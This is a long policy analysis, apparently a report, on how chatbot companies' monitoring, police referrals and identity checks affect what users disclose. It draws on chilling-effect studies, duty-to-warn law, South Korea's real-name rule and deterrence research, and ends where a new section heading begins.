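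Part of this apparently large and lasting effect has other causes. Views of English Wikipedia as a whole fell by about 15 percent in the same month, so Penney compared the terrorism articles with others that readers had less reason to avoid.

| Wikipedia articles | Drop in June 2013 |
|---|---|
| 30 terrorism articles that raters found most sensitive | 26% (25% after a statistical correction) |
| 23 articles on domestic security, such as government agencies | 19% (7% after the same correction) |
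| 34 articles on infrastructure, such as bridges | 2% |
| All of English Wikipedia | about 15% |

The chilling effect could be from 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on which comparison is right. Penney describes the 19 percent drop in the security articles as statistically insignificant, but his appendix gives it a p-value of 0.010, which most researchers would call significant. The drop becomes insignificant only after correcting for the tendency of each month's figure to resemble the last. The evidence for a lasting effect is also fragile, because the change in the trend was not significant when he kept the Hamas article in the analysis.

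The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also explain the timing. If readers looked up explosives and jihad that spring, views would have risen before June, and their return to normal would have looked like a sudden drop. The spikes in the Hamas article show how strongly the news can affect what people read. Penney's comparison groups don't fully rule out this explanation, since the bombing would have led few people to read about comparison topics such as bridges.

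*Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (2015), by Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, uses weekly data on Google searches for 282 terms in the United States and its ten largest trading partners throughout 2013. The terms came from a Homeland Security list, a list of embarrassing topics and Google's own list of popular searches. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get the searcher into trouble with the government, a friend or someone else.

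After the disclosures, searches for the terms most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about two points relative to other terms, on an index that averaged 13 points. Marthews and Tucker call this a fall of roughly 10 percent, though two points out of 13 is closer to 15 percent. The fall was larger in the United States, at 3.3 points. They found no effect when they repeated the analysis as if the disclosures had happened in June 2012, so an ordinary summer lull is an unlikely explanation.

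Other details fit less well with the idea that fear of surveillance reduced searches. Outside the United States, people also made fewer searches that might get them into trouble with a friend, although the NSA was unlikely to tell their friends. The terms on the Homeland Security list scored only 1.62 out of 5 on average for trouble with the government, partly because the list includes words like "agriculture." The estimated size of the effect has also varied between versions of the study. Tucker had earlier put the fall in American searches at about 5 percent, in a summary published by Wittes (2014) in *Catherine Tucker on Google Trends and NSA Surveillance*.

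Google's index doesn't show whether people gave up on a question or asked it somewhere else. Some cautious users may have switched to DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises privacy, and found their answers there. DuckDuckGo had only 0.4 percent of Google's traffic at the end of 2013, but searches about dirty bombs are also a tiny share of all searches, so a small number of these users could account for part of the fall.

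People may hold back when companies watch them, as well as when governments do. In March 2012, Google began combining the data it held on each user across its services. Searches for sensitive terms such as "HIV," "abortion" and "bankruptcy" then fell by 3 to 7 percent relative to ordinary ones, with health terms falling most. The measured fall lasted only one or two months. This case resembles a chatbot user's position more than the Snowden case does, because no spy agency was involved.

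### Does the caution last, and is it real?

People report more caution than their behavior shows. Pew Research Center (2015) surveyed Americans almost two years after the disclosures. Of those who had heard of the surveillance programs, 25 percent said they had changed how they used technology "a great deal" or "somewhat," and 17 percent said they had changed their use of search engines that much. In a November 2013 survey by PEN, an organization of American writers, 28 percent of respondents said they had censored themselves. Writers who were angry about surveillance were probably more likely to respond, and both surveys may overstate how much people changed, because it is easier to report a new habit than to adopt one.

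Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* followed American web users for 30 weeks and found little change in their behavior. Bing searches for "privacy" rose by at most 0.003 percentage points in the week after the first Snowden reports, while searches for the royal baby rose by 1.5 points on the day Prince George was born. Use of Tor, which hides what people do online, grew by up to 10 percent, but only in the third to fifth weeks. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4 percent in the first week and then fell below their earlier level, even though the press kept reporting on surveillance.

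These results seriously challenge the idea that the disclosures made ordinary people keen to defend their privacy. They are weaker evidence against a chilling effect, because Preibusch measured interest in privacy and use of privacy tools. A person can stop looking up car bombs without searching for "privacy" or installing Tor. Avoiding a topic takes no effort, which may be why more people do it.

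Penney also cites a null result from an experiment by Yoan Hermstrüwer and Stephan Dickert, in which participants did not behave more conventionally online when others might see their embarrassing behavior. Other researchers he cites argue that people get used to being watched, so any effect soon fades. His own data cover little more than a year after the disclosures, which is too short a period to settle whether it does.

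Elizabeth Stoycheff, a communication researcher at Wayne State University, studied what people are willing to say online rather than what they read. People are already less likely to voice a political view when they think most others disagree, a pattern known as the spiral of silence (Wayne State University, *Professor Elizabeth Stoycheff dissects how online government surveillance affects social media*). Stoycheff tested whether surveillance makes this worse. She reminded a randomly chosen group of her 255 participants that the government monitors what people do online. She then showed all the participants a fictional Facebook post about American airstrikes in Iraq and asked how willing they would be to comment on it or share it.

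The people whose willingness to speak changed most were those who thought surveillance was necessary and had nothing to hide, according to Quartz's *research finds that government surveillance has a chilling effect on online discourse*. They were more willing to speak when they thought they were in the majority and less willing when they thought they were in the minority. This counts against the argument that only the guilty have a reason to worry. But the sample was small, the effect depended on a combination of beliefs, and participants only said what they would do. A private chat also has no audience to disapprove, so the result applies better to social media than to ChatGPT.

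Together, the studies indicate that a modest chilling effect is likely when surveillance is in the news. Their estimates of its size differ, and they provide little evidence that it lasts. None of them tracked individuals, so a fall of 10 percent could mean that everyone asked slightly less or that one person in ten stopped asking.

### Duties to warn

Psychotherapists have faced a similar problem for 50 years. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at the University of California, Berkeley, told his psychologist that he was thinking of killing a fellow student, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar and released him after he denied wanting to hurt her. Nobody warned Tarasoff, who was away. After she returned, Poddar went to her home and killed her, according to SMI Adviser, an information service for clinicians.

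Her parents sued, and in *Tarasoff v. Regents of University of California* (1976) the Supreme Court of California held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom their patient seriously threatens. Depending on the case, this could mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking some other step. Justice William Clark argued in dissent that patients would avoid treatment or hide their violent thoughts if they could not count on confidentiality, and that the new duty would therefore lead to more violence.

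The case is weak support for calling the police, because the clinicians had already called them before the killing. They had also tried to commit Poddar to a hospital and to persuade him to continue therapy, as *Tarasoff at Twenty-Five* points out. That article also says that under the state laws that followed, a warning was always enough to satisfy the duty. A therapist could therefore meet the legal obligation with a phone call, even if keeping the patient in treatment would have protected the victim better. California law now imposes only a duty to protect, according to *No duty to warn in California*. A therapist there can choose a reasonable way other than a warning to keep the victim safe.

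Almost 40 years after the ruling, the economist Edwards (2014) tested Clark's prediction in *Doing Their Duty*. States had adopted their laws at different times and in different forms, so he compared the change in each state's homicide rate after its law took effect with the change in other states over the same period. This method, a fixed-effects model, removes permanent differences between states as well as nationwide changes. Laws that made a warning mandatory raised the homicide rate by 0.4, or 5 percent. Homicide rates are normally given per 100,000 people, so that would be about 40 extra killings a year in a state of 10 million.

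Edwards suggests that patients may forgo treatment that would have prevented their violence. Therapists could also contribute to the effect by turning away patients who seem dangerous, or by not asking about violence because they might hear a threat they would have to report.

The size of the effect is hard to believe. In a state of 10 million with 800 homicides a year, suppose that therapy might have reached one killer in ten. Those people would account for 80 killings, and the law would have to raise that number by half to produce 40 more. Probably few patients know what their state's law says, but therapists do, and they often explain the limits of confidentiality at the first session.

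Other causes could also explain the result, because many states adopted their laws in the 1980s and 1990s, when crack cocaine and gang violence pushed up homicides much more in some places than in others. A fixed-effects model can't remove the effect of a local crime wave that happens to follow a new law. Edwards reports that the result survived changes to the model and falsification tests, which supports it, but economists have since shown that such models can mislead when states adopt a law at different times and its effect changes over the years. The classification of states is also open to dispute. Edwards counted 33 states with a mandatory duty in an earlier survey, while Herbert and colleagues had counted 27 in 2002.

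The study is still a useful warning that a duty to report can lead to deaths if it stops dangerous people from getting help, so we can't assume that more reports mean fewer killings. The same could happen with chatbots only if talking to one makes people less violent. A good therapist may well have that effect, but ChatGPT may calm some users and encourage others. If the plaintiffs in the Tumbler Ridge cases are right about its answers, it would have been better if the attacker had not talked to it at all.

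### What confidentiality does for teenagers and abuse victims

The best experiment on confidentiality and disclosure involved 562 students at three California high schools. Carol Ford and colleagues published it in the medical journal JAMA in 1997. Each student listened to one of three versions of a recorded visit to the doctor, assigned at random. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in one version, promised it with exceptions in another, and did not mention it in the third.

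Of the students who heard either promise, 46.5 percent said they would be willing to tell the doctor about sensitive matters such as sex, drugs and mental health, compared with 39 percent of those who heard no promise. The promises had a larger effect on whether students said they would return. Seventy-two percent would return to the doctor who promised complete confidentiality, 62 percent to the one who mentioned exceptions, and 53 percent to the one who didn't mention confidentiality.

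The students were imagining a visit, and real patients might behave differently. But random assignment makes this better evidence of cause and effect than the Snowden studies. It suggests that mentioning exceptions deters some patients, since fewer students would return to the doctor who mentioned them, but also that an honest promise with exceptions can be better than silence. This second finding may not apply to chatbot companies. Teenagers may expect a doctor to tell their parents, so even a limited promise reassures them, but the same promise would worry a chatbot user who had assumed that nobody else would ever read the chat.

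Mandatory reporting can deter domestic abuse survivors from seeking help and harm the people it is meant to protect. Some American states require doctors to tell the police about injuries from abuse. In 2020, Carrie Lippy and colleagues published a survey of nearly 2,500 survivors who had contacted a national hotline. More than a third had held back from seeking help because they feared that someone would have to report what they said. Most of those whose disclosures led to a report said it made their situation worse.

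These survivors had all contacted a hotline, so the survey left out anyone who no longer needed a hotline because a report had helped them. Opinion among victims is also more divided than the figures suggest. Michael Rodríguez and colleagues interviewed 1,218 women in emergency departments for a 2001 JAMA study. About 56 percent of those who had recently been abused supported mandatory reporting to the police, compared with 71 percent of the others. Many of the abused women who objected would have accepted a report made with their consent.

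A chatbot company can't easily ask for consent before reporting someone who seems to be planning a murder, but it could often ask a person who appears to be a victim. Referring her without her agreement would carry the risks that the survivors described. She also has less reason to trust the company than to trust a doctor, who can at least see her injuries and ask whether it is safe for her to go home.

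### What do chatbot users know and withhold?

Many people seem to think chatbots are more private than they are. In 2025, Jabari Kwesi and colleagues interviewed 21 Americans who had used general chatbots for their mental health. Some wrongly believed that the law protected these conversations as it does those with a licensed therapist. The Florida woman and the Brazilian farmer, who according to the authorities treated a chatbot like a diary, may have made a similar assumption. But their cases are poor evidence of what users in general believe, because people who hold back don't write the kind of messages that lead to arrest.

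In *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026) studied how people decide what to share with a chatbot. Ten computer science students spent an hour using a copy of ChatGPT for everyday tasks, such as writing emails and summarizing documents. The material contained names, addresses, health details and other personal information. The researchers did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. One to four days later, the students did similar tasks with a panel that appeared whenever they tried to send certain kinds of personal information. The panel highlighted the information and offered to delete it, make it vaguer or replace it with something fake.

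In the first session, the students concentrated on the task and paid little attention to privacy. With the panel, they became more aware of privacy and protected more information, sometimes by editing the text themselves. This fits the idea that users hold back when something reminds them of the risk and otherwise hardly think about it.

Ten students are too few to show how common this is, and the information they handled was not their own. Every student also used the panel in the second session, so some of the change could have come from practice. More importantly, Nezhad and colleagues studied whether people remove a Social Security number from an email, which is a different decision from whether to confess a violent thought. A user can replace a name and still get a good summary, but a user who leaves the violence out of a question about violent thoughts will get an answer to a different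 question.

Earlier interviews that Nezhad and colleagues discuss are slightly more relevant. Some ChatGPT users accepted the privacy risk for the benefits, some removed details by hand, and some avoided certain tasks. Users have also told researchers that they worry about human reviewers reading their conversations. But chatbots encourage people to open up by seeming anonymous, sympathetic and unlikely to judge them.

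Companies that sell privacy software also publish surveys in which large majorities say they worry about what chatbots do with their data. These surveys deserve little weight because the companies profit from the worry, the questions are often leading, and people who say they are "very concerned" may still tell ChatGPT about their medical symptoms.

The most useful evidence would show whether people changed what they asked after referrals made the news, but no public study appears to have examined this. Such a study could compare conversations before and after the Tumbler Ridge disclosures in February, the Florida arrest in the fall and OpenAI's announcement of more than 200 referrals on October 30. Anyone can download the number of views of a Wikipedia article, but OpenAI and Anthropic publish only occasional summaries of what people talk about.

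The companies themselves could compare how often users raised suicide, abuse or violent thoughts in the weeks before and after each date, much as Penney did. They would need to interpret the results carefully, because news of a shooting makes more people ask about shootings, which could hide a chilling effect. A fall in violent messages could also mean that harmless people had become frightened, that dangerous people had become cautious, or that jokers had stopped testing the system.

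### Whose silence costs most?

The losses probably fall mostly on a small number of people. Most conversations are about recipes, homework and code, and nobody has much reason to hold back from those. The people who lose most are those for whom V and L in the formula are both large, meaning that getting the answer and staying out of trouble both matter a great deal to them.

People in distress are the largest such group. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. On a service with 1 billion weekly users, that would be 1.5 million people. If one in ten of them kept quiet for fear of the consequences, 150,000 people a week would miss any help ChatGPT could offer, including the crisis lines it shows. OpenAI does not refer self-harm cases to the police, but someone who has read that it refers other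 conversations may not know that.

Some people in distress want somebody to notice. The middle school student near Seattle who wrote messages for Gaggle to pick up is one example, but she knew that someone at her own school would read them. A ChatGPT user does not know who the reviewer is or what that person will do.

Victims of violence have even more to lose from a mistaken police visit and may have fewer other ways to get help. A woman whose husband checks her phone bill can't call a hotline without risk, and a chat she can delete may be the only safe place to ask whether what he does is normal. If she decides the chat isn't safe either, she may not ask anyone.

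A reporter who pastes a leaked document into Claude to check a technical point could expose its source if the conversation reached the authorities. Careful reporters will keep such material out of chatbots anyway, which may be sensible. The loss is greater when they also avoid ordinary research on extremists or weapons, because their readers then learn less. The 28 percent of writers in PEN's survey suggests that some reporters would avoid such research, though the writers who responded may not be representative.

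Security and biology researchers mainly risk losing their accounts. Someone who tests hospital software for weaknesses asks many of the same questions as someone who wants to break into it, and a ban could take away a tool she uses every day. She can often ask a colleague or apply for special access where a company offers it. A student or hobbyist without an employer to vouch for him can do neither. When a researcher drops a question about a virus or a software flaw, the people the answer would have protected bear most of the loss, and the company won't learn of it from complaints.

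### If most users neither know nor care

One objection is that the chilling effect is mostly a worry of privacy scholars, since hundreds of millions of people still tell chatbots their secrets. News of referrals has not caused a mass departure from ChatGPT, and the students Nezhad and colleagues observed barely thought about privacy until a panel reminded them.

The reply is probably right about the average user, so a large fall in total use is unlikely. It is much less informative about the minority with the most to lose. If 1 percent of users stopped asking about abuse, suicide or their own violent thoughts, the effect on total traffic would be too small to see, but on a service with 1 billion users, 10 million people would have stopped asking.

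Users may also be indifferent because they know little about the surveillance. The fall in searches that Marthews and Tucker measured came only after newspapers described PRISM, which had been secret. AI companies now refer far more people to the police than they did a year ago, so there will be more arrests for the press to cover. The effect of each story may fade within months, as the effect of Google's 2012 change seems to have done, but regular coverage could keep renewing it.

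Not every silence is a harm, nor is every disclosure a benefit. A user who learns that employees can read flagged chats is entitled to keep her darkest thoughts to herself. A user who never learns this goes on writing freely, but only because she doesn't know the risk. If clear notices made many people hold back, that would be partly a drawback of the notices and partly a sign that those people had never meaningfully agreed to the monitoring.

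## What does identity verification cost, and whom does it stop?

Identity verification ties an account to a real person, usually through a government document or a face scan. It gives cautious users more to fear, because anyone who reads their chats could find out who wrote them. But it can also keep some banned users from coming back, and it lets a company give experts help that it refuses to strangers. Whether the benefits outweigh the harms depends largely on whether the company verifies everyone, only users it has flagged, or only those who want a capability it considers risky.

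### Who has to show identification now?

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic requires every user to submit an identity document. Persona, the company that runs identity checks for both, says in a customer story that asking everyone for a government ID "seemed excessive" to OpenAI. OpenAI chose to screen new users against sanctions lists instead.

OpenAI's age prediction is the nearest thing to a universal check. ChatGPT estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the topics they discuss and the times of day they use it. It moves users who it concludes may be under 18 to a teen version with less violence and no romantic roleplay. An adult can return to the regular version by giving Persona a live selfie, a government ID or, in Italy, possibly both. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth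 or an age estimate. Adults who refuse can usually stay in the teen version, so an adult mistaken for a minor either loses some features or hands over a picture of their face. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* quotes a user who would rather cancel his subscription than send a selfie.

Anthropic's spokesperson presented its checks on flagged users as a way for them to appeal instead of losing access, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users*. However, Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* lists broader triggers, including "routine platform integrity checks" and access to certain capabilities. Users must photograph a physical passport, driver's license or national identity card, and may have to take a live selfie, which the system turns into a face template. Persona holds the images, and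 Anthropic can view them when necessary, for instance to review an appeal.

Most of the other checks depend on what the user wants to do. Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025) reported that OpenAI introduced one in April 2025 for organizations that wanted to use its advanced models through its API. OpenAI said a small minority of developers were misusing its services. In February 2026 it added a program for cybersecurity work, which began with automated identity checks and later gained more tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. OpenAI now calls the program Daybreak. Individuals need a paid plan, a physical security key and a government ID, and OpenAI also considers signals such as the health of their device, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted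 cyber access*.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) is similar. It has three tiers, and individuals can join only the lowest, which covers work such as analyzing malware. In biology, OpenAI goes further and limits its specialized model to approved organizations, according to *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026).

| Check | What an individual submits | Who holds the images, and for how long | If the check fails |
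|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, age | Selfie, ID or both | Persona, up to 7 days | Teen version of ChatGPT |
| OpenAI, advanced models | ID, sometimes a selfie | Persona, reportedly up to a year | Existing access continues |
| OpenAI, cybersecurity | ID and further checks | Persona, reportedly up to a year | Ordinary access continues |
| Anthropic, flagged users | ID, sometimes a selfie | Persona, no published period | More attempts, then a request for help |
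| Anthropic, cybersecurity | ID, sometimes a selfie | Persona, no published period | Ordinary access continues; may reapply after 7 days |

The one-year figure is disputed. In February 2026, researchers who had examined Persona's code said that it allowed face data to be kept for three years and government IDs permanently, although OpenAI had said "up to a year," as Craig reported for DL News. Persona's founder, Rick Song, answered that three years was his company's maximum and that OpenAI's policy was one year, according to Blaze News. That would explain the difference for face data, but not the claim about permanent storage of IDs. Anthropic's privacy policy gives no retention period for documents, selfies or face templates, as CyberInsider pointed out. Anthropic promises only to keep personal data no longer than is reasonably necessary.

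### Can a check make a ban stick?

After OpenAI banned the Tumbler Ridge attacker, she opened a second account. A ban only works if the company can recognize a returning user, which is hard to do with an email address and easier with a passport. OpenAI already lets each person verify only one account or organization.

But a passport check wouldn't have kept her out the first time, because it doesn't show what someone intends. It might have stopped her second account, but only if OpenAI had required it of everyone opening an account. If the company verifies only flagged users, a banned person can register with a new email address and continue until the system flags them again. Enforcing bans therefore requires verifying everyone, which is the most expensive option. The company also has to keep some record of each person it bans, such as the document number, because deleting everything after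 a week could let them return.

Suppose a service with 1 billion users bans 1,000 people who are planning violence, and 500 of them try to return. If universal verification stops 60 percent of those 500, the service keeps out 300 people and verifies about 3.3 million users for each one. That could still be worthwhile if losing access to the chatbot prevented many attacks. But some of the 300 would use another service, and others never needed a chatbot to carry out their plans.

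The 60 percent is invented, and fake and borrowed identities could make the real figure much lower. In 2024, the news site 404 Media passed the identity check at the cryptocurrency exchange OKX with a picture of a fake British passport from OnlyFake, a service that charged $15 per document. A live selfie makes this harder, because the face has to match the document, but a user can still ask a brother to verify the account or pay a stranger to do it. The check mostly stops people who are impulsive, poor or badly prepared. Some of them are dangerous, so the check has some value, but the 200 planners who get through in the example will include the most careful. An account in somebody else's name could also lead the police to the wrong person.

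Anthropic and OpenAI probably ban some people more than once, but neither company publishes how many banned users return or how many of those identity checks catch.

### What verified experts gain

Identity verification also helps the company tell legitimate requests from malicious ones. A hospital's security engineer who asks Claude to test whether a flaw in the hospital's software is exploitable writes much the same request as a criminal who wants to break in. Unless the company can tell them apart, it must refuse both or help both. Knowing the engineer's identity and job lets it help her while still refusing strangers.

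A name alone isn't enough for Anthropic's higher tiers, which require evidence such as professional certifications, redacted reports of earlier tests and confirmation that somebody with authority over the systems being tested has approved each test. The company can learn much more about a person's intentions from this evidence than from a driver's license. A qualified tester can still attack a former employer, but her professional standing gives her a good deal to lose.

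She also gives up some privacy for the access. Anthropic requires most participants to let it retain their data, and an earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) said that the program requires human review of automated safety flags by default. The researchers Anthropic trusts most may therefore have less privacy from its staff than unverified users making harmless requests.

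Individuals benefit much less from these programs than organizations do. OpenAI generally offers independent researchers only the lower tier, Daybreak Blue, which does not reduce refusals on its newest flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra. A researcher who finds flaws in open-source software in her spare time can verify her identity and still not get the help that a researcher at a large firm gets.

### Proposals to copy the banks

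Since 2003, federal rules have required American banks to collect a customer's name, date of birth, address and identification number before opening an account, and to verify the customer's identity. Several proposals would extend these "know your customer" rules to AI.

In 2023, Microsoft proposed that developers of powerful AI know the cloud their models run on, their customers and their content. The same year, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* that cloud companies should verify customers who rent enough computing power to train the most advanced models. They wanted to close a gap in American export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting them over the internet.

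In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a broader rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The rule was based on two presidential orders, from 2021 and 2023, and the department had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the 2023 order in January 2025. Providers would have had to ask every customer, including Americans, enough questions to find out who was foreign.

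The argument for identity verification is stronger for cloud computing than for chatbots. Training a frontier model costs many millions of dollars, so the customers are few, nearly all are businesses, and most already sign contracts and pay traceable bills. Checking them exposes little private information. Shell companies and resellers can still hide the real customer, as they do in banking, but a government can investigate a few hundred large customers. A chatbot company would have to check hundreds of millions of people, who mostly want help with things like homework or a rash. Banks also verify customers partly because they must return each customer's money to the right person, which chatbot companies don't have to do.

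### South Korea's experiment

South Korea tried something close to universal verification for online comments. From July 2007, large websites had to verify the identity of anyone who wanted to post. Most used the resident registration number, a 13-digit number the government assigns to each citizen. The rule first applied to sites with around 300,000 daily visitors, and in 2009 the government extended it to those with 100,000. Users could still post under a pseudonym, but the site knew who they were and had to keep their details for six months after a post came down. A verified ChatGPT user is in a similar position, since the company knows their name but the public does not.

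Supporters hoped that people would be less abusive if the authorities could find them. The Korea Communications Commission, the regulator, found that malicious comments fell from 13.9 percent of all comments before the rule to 13.0 percent a year later. This comparison can't separate the rule's effect from that of other changes, such as the huge protests over American beef imports in spring 2008, which gave Koreans more to argue about. The rule may therefore have reduced abuse more than the regulator's figures suggest. Daegon Cho and colleagues, in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (2012), found a significant overall fall in swearing and insults, although not in every group of users. The rule seems to have had a small effect on ordinary rudeness, but these findings provide no evidence about people who are planning violence.

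The rule was easy to avoid. In 2009, Google turned off uploads and comments on the Korean version of YouTube rather than verify users' identities, but Koreans could still post by changing their country setting. The use of other people's registration numbers was also a familiar problem. In 2006, many Koreans discovered that strangers had used their numbers to open accounts in the online game Lineage.

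Then, in July 2011, hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of the portal Nate and the social network Cyworld, in a country of about 50 million people. The stolen data included names, phone numbers and encrypted registration numbers. Korean websites had been collecting these numbers long before 2007, so the rule was not solely to blame for the breach, but it had given them a legal reason to continue. The theft also left people less protected against impostors, because a registration number that criminals can buy is weak evidence of who is typing it. At the time, Koreans could hardly ever change a stolen number.

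In August 2012, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck the rule down. It accepted that the government's aim was legitimate but found that less intrusive methods were available. The police could trace an offender through an internet address, and a victim could have a post removed or sue for damages. The court saw no meaningful fall in illegal posts and noted that users had moved to foreign sites. The harms it cited were the loss of anonymous speech, the exclusion of people without a registration number, such as foreigners, and the risk of leaks.

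The court's point about less intrusive methods applies only partly to chatbots. The police seem to have found the users in Florida, Brazil and South Korea whom AI companies reported, and no account of those cases mentions an identity check. Payment records and internet addresses were probably enough. But someone who uses a free account through a service that hides their internet address is harder to find, and a verified name could save time if an attack is hours away.

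### What happens to the documents?

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, had a smaller breach in 2025 that more closely resembles the situation of AI companies. Hackers got into a system that an outside contractor used for customer support. Discord said about 70,000 users might have had photographs of their government IDs exposed. The hackers claimed to have more than 2 million images, which Discord called false and part of an extortion attempt.

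Many of those users had sent their documents to appeal a decision about their age. Adults whom Discord had mistaken for children were therefore more exposed than adults whose age it never questioned. AI companies could create the same risk on a larger scale. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals against bans in the first half of 2026. If it had required a document for each, Persona would have collected more than five times as many documents as Discord said had been exposed.

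Deleting identity documents quickly greatly reduces what a thief can steal, but only if the company does it as promised. Tea, an app on which women warned each other about men, told users it would delete their verification pictures, but about 13,000 of the selfies and IDs leaked in July 2025. Using a specialist such as Persona keeps the documents separate from the chats, but it also puts the documents of many companies' customers in one place. According to The Next Web, people found roughly 2,500 accessible Persona files on a server authorized for US government use, though it is unclear how sensitive the files were.

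In Illinois, users can sue a company that collects their face templates without proper consent, with penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation. Facebook settled a claim under that law for $650 million. Most people live in places without a comparable law.

A leaked passport does much more harm if someone can match it to two years of chats. A blackmailer who finds an anonymous chat about an affair has to work out who wrote it. If the user's identity was verified, anyone who steals the company's records or obtains them by court order can use them to identify the writer. Anthropic says it will share verification data only with its contractors and where the law requires it to respond to valid legal process. That is a reasonable limit, but it doesn't help a dissident whose own government uses the legal process to get the data.

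In a mild example of this from Korea in 2010, the portal Naver gave police one user's details without a warrant. Police were investigating people who had shared a clip in which the figure skater Kim Yuna seemed to dodge a minister's hug. A private chat log can be far more damaging than that clip, which was public and fairly silly.

Paying customers lose less anonymity from an identity check, because the company already has their credit card number and usually their name. The people with the most to lose are those who use a free account because nothing connects it to them, such as a teenager asking about his sexuality or a woman asking about her husband's violence.

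### Who can't pass?

The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. In the United States, a 2023 University of Maryland survey suggested that about 7 million adult citizens had no current photo ID of any kind. Others have a document they can't use, perhaps because an abusive partner keeps it or it shows a name and sex they have since changed.

The companies' own requirements exclude more people. Both reject mobile driver's licenses and photocopies. OpenAI accepts documents only from supported countries and does not offer Daybreak everywhere. In *Requesting Staff Assistance*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer says that his Taiwanese identity card, which is in Chinese, did not match the English name on his account. The system locked him out, and he could not try again with his passport. One complaint can't show how common such failures are,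 but they will mainly affect people whose names are not written in the Latin alphabet.

Mistakes in verification can be difficult to correct. According to OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, OpenAI staff cannot manually override a result or give details about the decision. OpenAI recently removed some individuals from Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its verification process. It apologized and told them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

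### Flagged users or risky capabilities?

If a flag triggers an identity check, people flagged by mistake also have to reveal who they are. In the invented example used earlier to estimate false flags, 810 planners and about 10,000 harmless users remained after human review. If the company asked all of them for a passport, more than nine in ten of the passports it received would probably belong to harmless people.

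The check would also do little to separate dangerous users from harmless ones. Suppose that 60 percent of the planners refuse to show a document, and that 30 percent of the harmless users also fail to show one, because they dislike the idea or have no document. The group that shows nothing would then contain 486 planners and 3,000 harmless people, so 14 percent of it would be dangerous, compared with 7.5 percent of all users before the check. Among those who comply, 4.4 percent would be dangerous. A company that treated refusal as proof of guilt would be wrong about six times out of seven.

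An identity document can resolve some flags by showing that a user is over 18 or that one person isn't running 50 accounts. For a user flagged for those reasons, a chance to show a passport is better than a ban. A passport doesn't help a novelist flagged for a murder scene, because it can't prove that she is writing a novel. Biometric Update's *Update on identity, age verification for Claude prompts user pushback* quotes Anthropic's policy, under which the company collects verification data "if you choose to do so," but someone who would otherwise lose two years of work in an account has little choice.

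When an identity check is tied to a capability, the user knows in advance what she will get and can decide whether it is worth showing a passport. If she declines, she keeps the ordinary service and nobody has accused her of anything. The company also stores fewer documents than if it verified every user, because far fewer people apply. But the choice is real only as long as the ordinary service remains useful. In *We need to talk about org verification*, a developer complained that OpenAI had put its o3 model, summaries of the model's reasoning and image generation behind an identity check, though it advertised them like any other product. If companies attach checks to whatever is newest, developers who want to stay competitive will have to verify, and the system will gradually come to resemble verification for everyone.

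Identity checks for particular capabilities also can't do much about the cases that led to calls for tighter control. They work for hacking tools and virology because a company can withhold specific help that most people don't need. A person planning a shooting needs hardly any specialized help, and any user could have had the conversations that worried OpenAI's reviewers in June 2025. A company that required a passport for talking about violence would also have to require one from crime writers, frightened wives and people who are merely angry.

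## Does surveillance deter misuse or move it to unmonitored models?

Surveillance probably does both. Some would-be misusers give up when they expect to get caught, and others switch to an unmonitored model. Which effect is larger depends on how good that model is and how many people bother to switch. No public study appears to have measured this for chatbots, so most of the evidence comes from research on crime and from other parts of the internet.

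### What makes people give up

The formula for the nurse's question about insulin also applies to a man who wants ChatGPT to help him plan a robbery. He won't ask if q × L is greater than V, where q is how likely he thinks he is to get caught, L is the harm he would suffer if caught, and V is the value of the help to him. According to the formula, doubling q should deter him as much as doubling L.

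Research on crime suggests that the chance of getting caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department's research agency, calls the certainty of getting caught "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment." It draws on a 2013 essay by the criminologist Daniel Nagin. Nagin's *Deterrence* states more precisely that the certainty of apprehension deters people, not the severity of the consequences. NSI (2024), an American research firm, ranks the speed of punishment between certainty and severity, and adds that people's estimates of the risk often, but not always, affect how much they break the rules.

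Making people expect a quick response should therefore deter more of them than making the response harsher. But q is the chance as the man perceives it, which may differ from the real one. A patrol car deters a burglar because he can see it, whereas a hidden camera only helps the police find him afterwards. If the man thinks nobody reads his chats, q is zero, and monitoring won't deter him even if it lets the company catch him.

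OpenAI and Anthropic fall in between, because they disclose their monitoring but some users evidently don't know about it. Each arrest that reaches the news makes the monitoring less secret. That may persuade some people to give up, but it also leads others to hide, and it raises q for both the nurse and the robber.

Some of the most dangerous people may respond very little to monitoring. Someone who types a threat at five in the morning in a rage is probably not estimating q. Someone who expects to die in the attack, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did, has no reason to fear a prison sentence. He may still worry that the police will stop him beforehand, but that gives him a reason to conceal his plan rather than abandon it. Monitoring such people saves lives mainly by catching them, and it catches more of them if they don't know about it.

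### Warnings to people looking for illegal material

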